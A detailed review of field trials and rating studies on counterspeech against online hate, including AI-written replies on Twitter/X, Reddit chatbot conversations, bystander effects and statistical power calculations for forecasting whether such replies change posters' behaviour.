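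The same problem affects *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, an analysis of more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter. It found the least hate after plain opinions without insults. But people may be more likely to state an opinion calmly when the discussion is already calm.

### Why the results differ

The trials' results differ partly because they measured different outcomes. Both trials that measured deletion, which takes one click, found an increase. The evidence that people post less hate in the following weeks is weaker and less consistent.

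The trials also differed in the kinds of people they included. The users in Siegel and Badaan's trial posted an anti-Shia tweet about every three days on average, so their rate had plenty of room to fall. The Americans in the perspective trial posted mostly about other things. The newcomers on Reddit may not yet have had friends in the community or a reputation to protect, and Hickey and colleagues suggest that many were only casually considering its ideas.

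How much the sender matters is less clear. Munger varied the sender and kept the message the same, while the two later trials of empathy varied the message and sent it from deliberately anonymous accounts. No trial has varied both, so we don't know whether empathy would work better from a prominent member of the poster's own group, or whether that sender would need empathy.

The results may also depend on when the trials ran. All four ended before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and Hickey and colleagues cite evidence that hate speech there rose by 50% afterwards. An appeal to the platform's norms is probably less convincing where abuse is more common.

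### How large a benefit is plausible

The largest estimates are probably too high. A small trial can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so the published effects of small trials tend to be exaggerated. The empathy messages tested in 2021, for example, raised deletions by 8.4 percentage points. Gennaro and colleagues put them in the same category as messages about a hurt friend or colleague, which raised deletions by only about 3 points in their own larger trial.

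For a single reply from an account with no special standing, a reasonable upper estimate is therefore 4 to 8 extra deletions per 100 replies and perhaps a third fewer hateful posts over the next four weeks. The effect on later posts could be close to zero. Replies from a respected authority might have a much larger effect, but only one trial supports that.

Effects this small also make it hard to show that AI does better than people. If an AI's replies had twice the effect of the perspective messages, they would raise deletions from 5.1% to 12.3% instead of 8.7%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 1,100 posters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the AI's advantage. That is more than three times the average number who received each perspective message.

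## Field trials of counterspeech written by AI

At least three teams have sent AI-written messages to people who had just posted something hateful or abusive. Bär and colleagues ran the most direct test. In their data, the AI's replies brought no clear benefit, and the signs of harm are weak and mostly not specific to AI. The warning in their paper's title, that generative AI may backfire, is broader than these results support.

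### A single reply on Twitter/X

Bär and colleagues searched Twitter/X for slurs and other keywords on weekdays between 7 June and 26 July 2024, then read the results to pick out hateful posts. They left out organisations, probable bots and people who had posted fewer than five times in the past week. This gave them 2,778 people. They later dropped 99 who had changed their privacy settings or lost their accounts and 15 who asked to leave the study, which left 2,664.

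The researchers had randomly assigned these people to five groups of about 533 each. The control group got no reply. One group got a generic message drawn at random from five that appealed to empathy, and another got one drawn from five that warned of consequences. The other two groups got replies that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, had written for their particular posts, empathetic in one group and warning of consequences in the other. The researchers asked the model for 30 to 40 words and checked the tone of every reply. The replies came from accounts that had unisex names and looked like those of ordinary users, and the posters were not told that an AI was involved.

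| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| AI empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| AI warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

These are raw averages. Bär and colleagues then adjusted for differences between people, such as how many followers they had and how hateful their earlier posts were. After adjustment, the generic warning reduced hateful posts by 1.03 per person (p = 0.022), or about 11%. No other reply significantly reduced hateful posts, and no reply significantly increased deletions.

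The counts of hateful posts cover at most the latest 100 posts from each person. For someone who posts 50 times a day, the counts cover only the last two days of the fortnight, so the trial could have missed a brief effect on the most active people.

### Worse than what?

A reply backfires if people behave worse after it than they would have with no reply. Three of the trial's four statistically significant main comparisons look unfavorable to AI, but only one of those three compares AI replies with no reply, so only that one is relevant to whether AI replies backfired.

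| Comparison | Outcome | Adjusted difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic warning and no reply | Hateful posts | 1.03 fewer | 0.022 |
| AI warning and generic warning | Hateful posts | 0.84 more | 0.032 |
| AI empathy and no reply | Deletion | 2.89 pp less | 0.0345 |
| AI empathy and generic empathy | Change in toxicity | 2.80 pp higher | 0.048 |

People who got the AI's warning posted more hate than people who got the generic warning, but not more than people who got no reply. After adjustment, all four kinds of reply were associated with slightly fewer hateful posts than no reply. The estimated reduction from the AI's warning was about 0.2 hateful posts per person (1.03 minus 0.84), which is indistinguishable from zero. On this evidence, an organisation choosing between the two warnings should prefer the generic one.

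The toxicity result is also a comparison between two kinds of empathetic reply. Neither kind differed significantly from no reply. The adjustment cut the gap between the two kinds from 6.75 to 2.80 percentage points, so more than half of the raw gap reflected differences between the people in the two groups.

The AI's empathetic replies did do worse than no reply on deletion. About 20 people in that group deleted their post, compared with about 38 in the control group. But only about 21 people deleted their post after a generic empathy message written by people. The adjusted effect was a fall of 2.62 points for the generic messages (p = 0.055) and 2.89 points for the AI's replies (p just below 0.05), so the two results are practically identical. If something went wrong here, the empathetic approach, or the way both sets of messages carried it out, is a likelier cause than the use of AI.

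Combining the two empathy groups slightly strengthens the evidence against empathy. A simple comparison of 41 deletions among 1,066 people with 38 among 533 gives a p-value of about 0.01. This seems to conflict with the human-written trials, in which empathy increased deletions. Bär and colleagues suggest that Twitter/X had become more hostile since those trials, so people faced fewer repercussions for abuse. The wording may also have contributed. One of the generic messages included the line "Together, we can build a kinder world", which someone who has just posted a slur can easily dismiss as preaching.

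The outcomes are also inconsistent. People who got the AI's empathetic replies deleted the fewest posts and had the largest rise in toxicity, but by the unadjusted estimate they wrote 0.89 fewer hateful posts than the control group. If the replies had made people more hostile, all three measures should have worsened.

### How much could be chance

The trial had 18 main comparisons. Twelve compared four kinds of reply with no reply on three outcomes, and six compared AI replies with generic ones for two strategies on the same outcomes. If none of the replies had any effect, about one of the 18 comparisons would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

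The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the usual threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 ÷ 18 = 0.0028. The smallest of the four p-values is 0.022, about eight times the new threshold, so none of the results remains statistically significant.

Bonferroni is a strict correction, and with 18 independent tests, chance alone would produce four or more significant results in only about 1% of trials. But these tests overlap. The group that got the generic warning appears in both comparisons of hateful posts, so if its members happened to be unusually restrained that fortnight, this alone could produce two of the trial's four significant results. One or two of the effects may well be real, but the trial can't show which. Bär and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which guards against choosing convenient outcomes afterwards, but a planned test can still come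 out significant by chance.

The comparison of the two warnings also depends on the statistical model. Bär and colleagues ran another analysis that allowed the effects to differ between ordinary users and Premium subscribers. The difference between the AI's warning and the generic one was then no longer significant (p = 0.107), partly because the estimate now covers only non-subscribers, a smaller group. The same analysis found that subscribers responded worse than other users to the AI's empathetic messages, posting more hate (p = 0.012) and becoming more toxic (p = 0.024). These tests are in addition to the 18 others, so they need at least as much caution.

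### How small an effect the trial could detect

Bär and colleagues consider it unlikely that they missed a small benefit for lack of participants, because their sample was much larger than those of earlier studies. But each comparison with silence used only two of the five groups, or about 1,066 people. The smallest effect that such a comparison can reliably detect follows from three steps:

1. **Spread of the outcome.** For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). With 7.13% deleting, it is 0.0713 × 0.9287 = 0.0662.
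2. **Standard error of the difference.** With 533 people in each group, it is √(2 × 0.0662 ÷ 533) = 0.0158, or 1.58 percentage points. This is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce.
3. **Detectable effect.** To have an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. That is 2.8 × 1.58 = 4.4 points.

The true figure is closer to 5 percentage points, because the variance is also larger in a group where more people delete their posts. The trial was likely to detect an effect only if a reply raised deletions from about 7% to about 12% or more.

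The same method works for hateful posts, although Bär and colleagues report the p-value instead of the standard error. A p-value of 0.022 puts the estimate 2.29 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 1.03 ÷ 2.29 = 0.45 posts. The detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.45, or about 1.3 posts, which is 14% of the control group's 9.07 posts.

The messages tested by Gennaro and colleagues raised deletions by 3.6 points. The Twitter/X trial had only about a 54% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and would have needed about 980 people in each group for an 80% chance. The trial was larger than earlier studies, but this doesn't mean it was large enough, because those studies were also too small to detect modest effects.

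Low power doesn't show that the AI's replies worked but went undetected. Once the results are in, confidence intervals are a better guide than power. Working back from the published p-value gives a range of −5.6 to −0.2 points for the effect of the AI's empathetic replies on deletion. For the AI's warnings, the raw percentages give a range of about −4.8 to +1.0. Both ranges exclude a rise of 3.6 points. The effect on hateful posts is less clear, because the AI's warning might have prevented about one post per person or caused slightly less than one.

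The apparent harm is probably exaggerated too. The standard error in the adjusted analysis was about 1.4 points, so an estimated effect on deletion had to reach about 2.7 points to be statistically significant, and the estimate for the AI's empathetic replies was only just above that.

### Author, tailoring and wording

The trial can't separate the effect of AI authorship from that of tailoring, because people wrote all the generic replies and the AI wrote all the tailored ones. Even a convincing difference between the two kinds of reply could be due to either factor or both.

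The AI's warnings also differed from the generic ones in content. The AI was instructed to explain why the post was harmful and then warn of the consequences for the poster. Its reply to an antisemitic slur about a musician was mostly about discrimination and violence against others, and mentioned the poster's reputation only at the end. The generic warnings were mostly about the poster. One included the phrase "Protect your future self", which sounds like advice, whereas much of the AI's reply was an accusation. A different prompt could have removed this difference.

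The messages were also often only slightly tailored. Two of the three AI warnings that Bär and colleagues print as examples use an almost identical phrase about damage to the poster's "personal and professional reputation", and none of the three gives a fact the poster might not have known. The AI therefore made little use of its ability to supply relevant information, which seems to make it persuasive in longer conversations.

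Some of the posts were poor targets for any reply. The keywords included "nazi" and "parasite", and the printed examples include a post calling Joe Biden a Nazi. The AI replied that such labels disrespect the victims of the real Nazis. Someone insulting a politician may not think a rebuke about hate speech applies to him. This problem affects all the groups equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but it may have weakened the effect of every kind of reply.

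Bär and colleagues suspect that some posters recognised the replies as AI-written and felt deceived. That is possible, especially for the empathetic replies, but the trial did not ask people what they thought. In a separate survey of 500 people, readers were equally likely to recognise AI-written and human-written warnings as warnings, so the AI had evidently written warnings.

It is unclear whether a stronger model would have done better. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and saw no difference in quality between its replies and Llama 3's. Llama 3 is now far behind the leading models, but in single political messages, larger models had little advantage over smaller ones that could already write competently.

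### Private conversations on Reddit

A 35-word public reply is too short for an AI to argue much, and the audience gives the poster a reason not to back down. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, avoided both problems by inviting people to a private conversation. They worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities, which had between 464,000 and 37 million members and covered subjects including cute animals, social skills and India.

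Between August 2023 and April 2024, the researchers invited 7,393 people who had just had a comment removed that an automated tool had also scored as toxic. Of these, 893 (12%) agreed to take part without payment. The researchers randomly assigned 340 to a control group that had no conversation and 553 to talk with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or, later, GPT-4. It matters that everyone in both groups had agreed to take part, because people who accept such an invitation may be readier to change than those who ignore it.

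Apart from a plain version that simply explained why the comment was inappropriate, the chatbots used three strategies:

- **Stories.** The chatbot told stories about the dangers of toxic comments and the benefits of changing.
- **Norms.** It cited the community's rules and could point out that most members never post anything toxic.
- **Self-reflection.** It asked what makes an online conversation productive, or whether the person had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of.

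In the first wave, the researchers tested the plain version, the stories and the norms. The chatbot opened by quoting the removed comment and asking why the person had written it. Many people became defensive or found the chatbot condescending. In the second wave, the researchers tested only self-reflection, using a more casual chatbot that did not dwell on the removed comment.

| | First wave | Second wave |
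|---|---|---|
| People invited | 1,995 | 5,398 |
| Agreed to take part | 396 (20%) | 497 (9%) |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Effect on having another comment removed | −2.4 pp (−13.2 to 8.4) | +0.2 pp (−8.0 to 8.5) |

The second wave went more smoothly, but the new approach may not be the only reason, because people were not randomly assigned to waves. The new invitation asked for a general chat about how people behave on Reddit, and only 9% of those invited accepted, compared with 20% in the first wave, so those who did may have been more reflective to begin with.

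In a typical conversation, each side sent three messages over about 21 minutes. Some people were frank about their behaviour. One explained he had been lonely and had reacted angrily when strangers online rejected him. Others knew they were being toxic and didn't mind, because they enjoyed venting or thought their targets deserved it. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" Several people first defended what they had written and later admitted they shouldn't have written it.

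Foote and colleagues tracked people for four weeks after the removed comment and found that the counterspeech had no significant effect on how toxic their comments were, how many they wrote or whether moderators removed another one. In the second wave, they also found no effect on whether Reddit suspended the account. No single strategy made a significant difference.

The result is imprecise. About 60% to 70% of people in the control groups had another comment removed within the four weeks. Combining the two waves with a standard formula gives an estimate that the conversations lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 points lower to 6 points higher. The trial is good evidence against a large effect on this group, but it could have missed a reduction of 5 points.

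Foote and colleagues suggest that the people who had good conversations rarely misbehaved anyway, so they had little room to improve. Consistent with this, people whose earlier comments were more toxic had more hostile conversations. But the explanation can't apply to everyone, because many people in the control groups soon had another comment removed. People who reflected on their behaviour also improved no more than those who didn't.

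People may also have meant what they said but found the habit hard to break. Many already knew that their comments were wrong, so a chatbot that pointed this out told them nothing new. Some may have expressed regret out of politeness. In either case, a trial that judged the chatbots by what people said to them would have reported a success that did not appear in later comments.

Even if a conversation reduced later removals by 10 points among the 12% who accepted, the reduction among everyone invited would be only 1.2 points.

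The participants were also not quite the people counterspeech is meant for. The removed comments that Foote and colleagues quote are mostly swearing and personal insults, with little contempt for any social group. People who lose their temper have fewer convictions to give up than people who despise immigrants, so one might expect them to be easier to change. But the chatbots had no instructions to offer facts or evidence about the subject of the quarrel, so the trial did not test the method that worked best in the survey experiments.

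### Ratings that seem to contradict the Twitter/X trial

The title of a July 2026 study, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, appears to contradict Bär and colleagues, but the two studies measured different outcomes and used "generic" to mean different things.

The 2026 study used versions of Llama 2, an older Meta model, to write replies to 128 toxic comments from political communities on Reddit, but its researchers did not send the replies to anyone. They instead asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to rate on a five-point scale how likely each reply was to bring the commenter back to civil discussion. One group of 2,444 raters saw only the toxic comment and the reply, while another group of 2,353 also saw information about the conversation and the commenter. These ratings are bystanders' guesses about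 someone else's reaction, and the researchers warn against treating them as evidence of actual persuasion.

"Generic" has a different meaning in each study. In the 2026 study, the generic reply was an AI's answer to one particular comment, which Bär and colleagues would have called contextualized.

| What the writer knew | Name used by Bär and colleagues | Name used in the 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
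| Nothing about the post | Generic | Not tested |
| The post | Contextualized | Generic |
| The post and the conversation, community or user | Not tested | Contextualized |

Both studies could therefore be right. A generic warning might reduce hateful posts more than an AI reply based on the post alone, while readers prefer AI replies that also draw on the rest of the conversation.

Even the preference for more context is limited. People rated six contextualized versions, and only two matched or beat the baseline. One used the preceding messages, and the other also used ten of the commenter's earlier comments. Raters who had not seen the context gave the version with both kinds of information higher ratings than the baseline for persuading the commenter. Among raters who had seen it, only the version with the preceding messages alone was significantly better than the baseline on that question.

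The other four versions did worse on almost everything except sounding less artificial. Besides using context, all four had extra training on examples of counterspeech or Reddit comments, which damaged their replies. The replies averaged 12 to 19 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 56 to 74 for the models without this training. In one version, 91% of the replies contained no instruction or appeal to norms, so they didn't work as a request to behave better. In another, 13% were toxic themselves, although none of the toxic ones was among those that people rated. These results are better evidence about the effect of the training than about whether context helps.

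The raters also agreed very little on which replies were better. Automated scores could not replace their ratings, because the two versions that people liked best were among the worst on the study's automated measures of qualities such as relevance and diversity. Anyone who chose a counterspeech model by such scores could easily pick one whose replies readers would find unconvincing. Even readers' ratings don't measure what posters do in response to the replies.

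### Effects on bystanders

A reply may affect bystanders even when the poster ignores it. Podolak and colleagues tested this in August and September 2023 by replying to Polish tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees. GPT-4 wrote replies of up to 200 characters, often with a link to a news article or official source. The account that posted them had no followers and described itself as a bot.

To measure engagement, the researchers divided the likes a tweet gained over the following days by the views it gained. They compared tweets that got one of the 753 AI replies with 729 tweets that didn't. The 23% drop in engagement they emphasise comes from one of four comparisons.

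| Hateful tweet | Likes per 100 views, no reply | Likes per 100 views, AI reply | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a discussion, at least 10 new views | 3.46 | 2.66 | 0.027 |
| Start of a discussion, at least 100 new views | 3.65 | 3.37 | 0.279 |
| Reply to another tweet, at least 10 new views | 3.31 | 3.62 | 0.775 |
| Reply to another tweet, at least 100 new views | 3.79 | 3.19 | 0.148 |

The p-values appear to be one-sided, so they test only for a fall in engagement. The more usual two-sided value for the first comparison would be about 0.054, just short of significance before any correction for the four comparisons. Podolak and colleagues also report a p-value of 0.003 from a different method, but that method treated the average for tweets with an AI reply as exact and allowed for chance only in the other group.

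The fall was also much smaller among tweets with at least 100 new views. The measure is erratic for tweets with few views, since a single like on a tweet with ten views counts as ten likes per 100 views.

A more serious problem is that human reviewers removed tweets from the AI group after the random assignment. They checked every reply before posting it and rejected 168 as off topic, low quality or otherwise unsuitable, and the tweets those replies answered were dropped. The AI often failed on tweets with pictures, videos or links, which it couldn't interpret. Similar tweets stayed in the control group because there were no replies to reject.

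The two groups do seem to have differed. Among tweets that started a discussion, the top quarter in the control group each gained at least 1,701 views, compared with at least 606 in the AI group. A short reply from an unknown bot is unlikely to have reduced views by almost two-thirds. Tweets with videos or pictures may attract more attention, and perhaps more likes per view.

Gennaro and colleagues found a similar fall in likes after human-written replies, though it was also not significant after correction. This agreement makes it somewhat more plausible that a public objection discourages people from endorsing a hateful post. In the Polish trial, engagement was about the same whether or not the AI's reply linked to a source, but the links were not randomly assigned, so this comparison can't show whether they help.

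Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, used a chatbot called Civilbot to study bystanders' own views. They recruited people from online communities who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet in public discussions. Each participant read eight hateful posts on subjects they had chosen, along with Civilbot's reply to each. Participants answered questions about their attitudes before and after each reply, and the researchers also interviewed them.

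Civilbot's eight replies covered every combination of three choices: a question or a statement, a friendly or a critical tone, and an appeal to reason or to feeling. Appeals to reason included correcting a falsehood or warning of consequences. Appeals to feeling included condemning the poster or expressing support for the people attacked. Everyone saw all eight replies in random order, so each person served as their own comparison.

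Appeals to reason generally worked better, especially in a friendly tone. Participants saw Civilbot as credible and as a sign of what the community expects, but its shallow reasoning made it less persuasive. These results give some support to using real arguments to reach bystanders. On Twitter/X, however, the only reply that reduced hateful posts was a generic warning, so bystanders and the people who post hate may need different messages.

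Wang and colleagues found only subtle effects on what people felt inclined to do, and these went in both directions. A good reply encouraged some people to join in, while others felt the chatbot had already spoken for them. A poor reply put some people off but annoyed others so much that they wanted to step in and do better. All eight posts had a reply, so the study compares types of reply with one another and not with having no reply. It also recorded what people said they felt inclined to do rather than what they did, and its participants seldom speak up.

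If bots replace human objections, a campaign could reduce the total amount of counterspeech while appearing very active. The Polish trial offers some evidence against this worry. On tweets that started a discussion and gained at least ten views, replies rose from 0.32 to 0.81 per 100 views after the bot replied, not counting the bot's own. But Podolak and colleagues did not analyse who wrote the extra replies, which may have come from bystanders defending the refugees or from the original posters arguing with the bot.

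## How to predict whether an AI-written reply will change behaviour

An organisation has to choose its replies before it can see how posters react. It could predict their reactions from ratings of the replies, scores from another language model, attitude change in surveys or the results of earlier field trials. Research on AI-written counterspeech relies mostly on ratings and model scores. *Beyond automation* (Cosola, Paciello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies in which people helped to write or assess such replies, and found that only a few tested the replies in real online settings.

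### Ratings by readers

Ratings are cheap and quick to collect. In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026), paid participants compared replies in the style of an anti-hate charity, replies in the style of a fact-checker, and a mixture of the two. The mixture scored highest on challenging the facts, challenging the stereotype and discouraging others from agreeing with the claim. The study calls this effectiveness, but the participants were guessing how other people would react. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) more carefully describes persuasiveness and empathy as perceived qualities of the text.

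Raters also disagree with each other. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports agreement of 0.188 on which debater was more persuasive, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overall ranking of the 22 debaters was still stable because averaging many judgements removes much of the noise, but averaging doesn't help if raters are judging the wrong thing.

The usual defence of ratings is a meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. Across 40 results, it found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. But this correlation compares people, and a campaign needs to compare messages. Suppose that three people read a witty reply defending refugees and three others read a plain one:

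| | Ratings of the reply | Support for refugees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Witty reply | 4, 6, 8 (average 6) | 3, 5, 7 (average 5) |
| Plain reply | 3, 5, 7 (average 5) | 4, 6, 8 (average 6) |

Across the six people, ratings and support correlate at 0.83, perhaps because people who already sympathise with refugees rate any pro-refugee message highly. But the reply with the higher rating is less effective than the other.

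### Scores from software

Automated measures of a reply can be a poor guide even to how readers rate it. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* ranked seven types of reply by automated measures and by readers' ratings. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.05 when readers saw only the comment and reply, and −0.43 when they also saw the context. With only seven types, chance could easily produce a correlation of −0.43, so the measures may not consistently favour replies that readers rate lower, but there is no sign that they are useful.

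A language model can also judge replies. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) compared 12 open models with experts on 1,400 replies written by people. When they scored single replies, the highest agreement between a model and the experts was 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts gave 95% of the replies one of the two lowest scores for coherence, which left the models little variation to match. But when the models picked the more coherent of two replies, two of them had an agreement of 0.76 with each other and at most 0.21 with the experts. A campaign that used several models to check one another could therefore mistake a shared bias for accuracy. One such bias may favour machine-written text. Cosola and colleagues cite research in which a judge model often scored AI-written replies above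 the ones people preferred.

The models that Alali and colleagues tested are well behind the current leaders, and a better model might judge replies more as the experts do. But it would still be predicting expert opinion, which the study did not compare with what posters did.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026) has the best evidence in favour of model judges. It used real debates in which the people addressed could award a "delta" to a reply that had shifted their view, and the judge's scores separated the replies that earned deltas from the others well. But people who award deltas are willing to say in public that they have changed their minds, which someone posting abuse may refuse to do.

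General tests of persuasiveness are a poor guide to whether a model's reply will change behaviour. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated tests on the same 15 language models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.25. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. The rankings differ partly because some models refuse manipulative tasks and score zero when they do, so the tests measure willingness as well as skill. None of the nine tests involved answering a hateful post or measured how a real person reacted.

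### Effectiveness as a list of features

Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025), in *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content*, define effectiveness by what a reply contains. They scored 4,214 replies on six features:

- **Clarity, evidence, rebuttal and fairness**, each from 1 to 3. A reply with several pieces of evidence gets 3 for evidence, and one with none gets 1.
- **Emotional appeal and audience adaptation**, each 0 or 1. The second means that the reply matches the tone and complexity of the hateful post.

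The six scores averaged 1.62 for replies written by experts and 1.34 for replies by ordinary Twitter users. Damo and colleagues then trained a program to assign the scores. Its F1, which combines false alarms and misses into one number, was 0.96 out of a possible 1. When they trained programs on one set of replies and tested them on the other, the best F1 was only 0.66. The 0.96 was also partly easy to achieve, because almost every reply got a 1 for audience adaptation.

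The 0.96 measures how well a program can copy the annotators' scores. Those scores were not based on any poster's behaviour, and Damo and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether high-scoring replies reduce hateful posting. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because the only type of message that seemed to reduce hateful posts in the 2024 Twitter/X trial was a generic warning about consequences. Such a warning would get the minimum score for both evidence and rebuttal, since it contains neither.

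### Attitudes and earlier trials

Attitude change is at least an effect on the reader. It had almost no correlation with signing in the petition experiments, but a much larger body of research suggests that it can help predict which version of a message will change behaviour more. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) drew on 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message and found that the relative effectiveness of the versions was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

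Both results can be right. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies and found that the choice between common alternatives, such as a story or a plain argument, usually matters little. When two versions are almost equally persuasive, chance can change which one does better in one or two experiments, but hundreds of studies together may still show a pattern.

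If a campaign has no data on behaviour, a survey of attitudes is a reasonable way to choose between two drafts, but it can't predict how many people will delete their posts. One draft may move attitudes by 6 points and the other by 4 without either affecting deletion.

Of these predictors, only earlier field trials measured what hateful posters did, and even forecasts based on them can be wrong. The trials of human-written replies suggested that empathy would increase deletions, but in the 2024 trial it reduced them.

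### Forecasting how a poster will react

In *Echoes of Discord*, Song, Perez and colleagues (2025) tried to predict posters' reactions directly. They collected 1.4 million comments from 42 Reddit communities where hate speech was common. They then used automated classifiers to find 5,723 cases in which someone answered a hateful comment with counterspeech and the conversation continued.

| What the hateful poster did next in that conversation | Share of cases |
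|---|---|
| Did not return | 33% |
| Returned with a comment that was not hateful | 47% |
| Returned with another hateful comment | 20% |

The best program was a version of BERT, an older and fairly small language model, that Song and colleagues had trained on these conversations. It predicted the three outcomes with an F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.31 for always guessing the most common outcome. Llama 3 scored 0.33 without special training and 0.46 with it.

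The 33% is not the share of posters whom counterspeech silences. Before looking for counterspeech, Song and colleagues removed replies that nobody answered, which were about 70% of all replies to hateful comments, so their data would not include a reply that ended the whole conversation. They also recorded only the immediate reaction, so a poster who left one conversation to post abuse in another would count as not returning.

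A more basic problem is that every poster in the data had received counterspeech. The program can learn what tends to follow a reply, but not the reply's effect, which is the difference between what follows it and what would have happened without it.

A program could use the tone of a reply to better predict whether someone will return with more hate, even if tone has no effect on what they do. To take an invented example, suppose that 40% of people who post vicious comments return with more hate, as do 10% of people who post mild ones, whatever reply they get. Suppose also that 80% of angry replies go to vicious comments, compared with 20% of calm replies. People will then return with more hate after 34% of angry replies (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%) and 16% of calm ones.

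Song and colleagues found more aggressive language in replies that came before the poster returned with more hate, and more respectful language in replies that came before other returns. The tone of the replies may have influenced the posters, or people may write more respectfully to posters who seem reasonable. The results also show that much depends on the poster. The best program scored 0.73 when given only the hateful comment, almost as high as when it was also given the replies.

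Such a forecast could help moderators decide which conversations to watch, but it is a poor way to choose whom to answer because it doesn't measure the effect of a reply. If a reply lowers the chance that a poster returns with more hate from 70% to 60%, it helps, even though the program would still correctly predict more hate. Replying to a poster whose chance is 5% with or without a reply would look like a success but have no effect.

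### A forecast with assumed numbers

Suppose that a campaign sends 10,000 replies, that 70% of the posters read them, and that 7% of posters would delete their posts anyway. If reading the reply raises the chance of deletion by 1 percentage point, the campaign produces 10,000 × 0.70 × 0.01 = 70 extra deletions. The last of the three assumptions matters most:

| Effect among readers | Change in deletions | Total deletions |
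|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 700 |
| +1 pp | +70 | 770 |
| +3 pp | +210 | 910 |
| −3 pp | −210 | 490 |

The forecast of 70 extra removals falls to 50 if only half of the posters read the reply, and rises to 90 if 90% do. But if the effect is −3 percentage points instead of +1, the campaign leaves 210 posts online that their authors would otherwise have removed. Better data on how many people read the replies can't make up for not knowing whether the replies help.

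Effects from field trials already include people who never read the reply, so multiplying them by 70% would adjust for non-readers twice. The perspective messages that Gennaro and colleagues tested raised deletions by 3.6 percentage points, or 360 more per 10,000 replies. The AI's empathetic replies in the 2024 trial lowered deletions by 2.89 percentage points, or 289 fewer per 10,000.

### How large a trial would have to be

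Suppose that a company claims its AI's replies raise deletions from 7% to 9%. For an 80% chance of detecting such an effect at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people in each group must be about

2.8² × (0.07 × 0.93 + 0.09 × 0.91) ÷ 0.02² = 7.84 × 0.147 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 2,900.

The company would need 5,800 people in total, in groups more than five times as large as in 2024. The total comes from the same calculation as the 2024 trial's smallest detectable effect, solved for the number of people.

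Halving the effect a trial is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs. An effect of 1 point among people who read a reply is 0.7 points among everyone sent one, and a trial would need about 22,000 people in each group to detect that 0.7-point difference.

A campaign can still learn from its own replies by answering only a randomly chosen half of the hateful posters it finds. With 10,000 posters, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1.5 points. An effect of +1 point would be too small to detect reliably, but the test would almost certainly reveal a 3-point effect among readers in either direction. The campaign would send 5,000 fewer replies than if it answered everybody, and nobody yet knows whether those replies would have helped.

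### Comparing a new use with past evidence

Until such trials exist, forecasts have to rely on studies of similar interventions. Seven features are worth comparing: format, length, consent, audience, apparent sender, outcome and follow-up. The table compares two possible sources of evidence for predicting the effect of a public one-line reply from a self-identified AI account.

| Feature | Planned reply | British policy conversations | 2024 Twitter/X trial |
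|---|---|---|---|
| Format | One public reply | Private conversation | One public reply |
| Length | 35 words | About 1,900 words from the AI | 30 to 40 words |
| Consent | None | Paid volunteers | None |
| Audience | People who posted hate | British adults | People who posted hate |
| Apparent sender | An AI | A person or an AI, not stated | An ordinary user |
| Outcome | Deletion | Agreement with a policy | Deletion and later posts |
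| Follow-up | Two weeks | Same session, then 5 to 10 months | Two weeks |

The policy conversations differ from the planned reply on every row, so their 13-point effect can't be used to predict the reply's effect. The Twitter/X trial differs only in the apparent sender, though it would also differ in the model if a newer one wrote the reply.

A forecast should start from the full 95% range of the closest study and widen it for each way the new case differs. In the Twitter/X trial, the estimated effect of the AI's warnings on deletions was −1.9 points, with a standard error of 1.5 and a 95% range of −4.8 to +1.0. Suppose the AI label and the newer model could each shift the effect by about a point in either direction. This figure is a guess, and another forecaster might use two points. If the errors are independent, their squares add, so the standard error becomes √(1.5² + 1² + 1²) = 2.1 and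 the range widens to roughly −6 to +2. Trials of human-written messages had better results, which is a reason to raise the upper end to about +4.

Widening a prediction's margin of error works only when the outcome being predicted is the same as the one measured, or nearly the same. A reader's rating of 4 out of 5 can't be converted into a number of deleted posts, however wide the margin.

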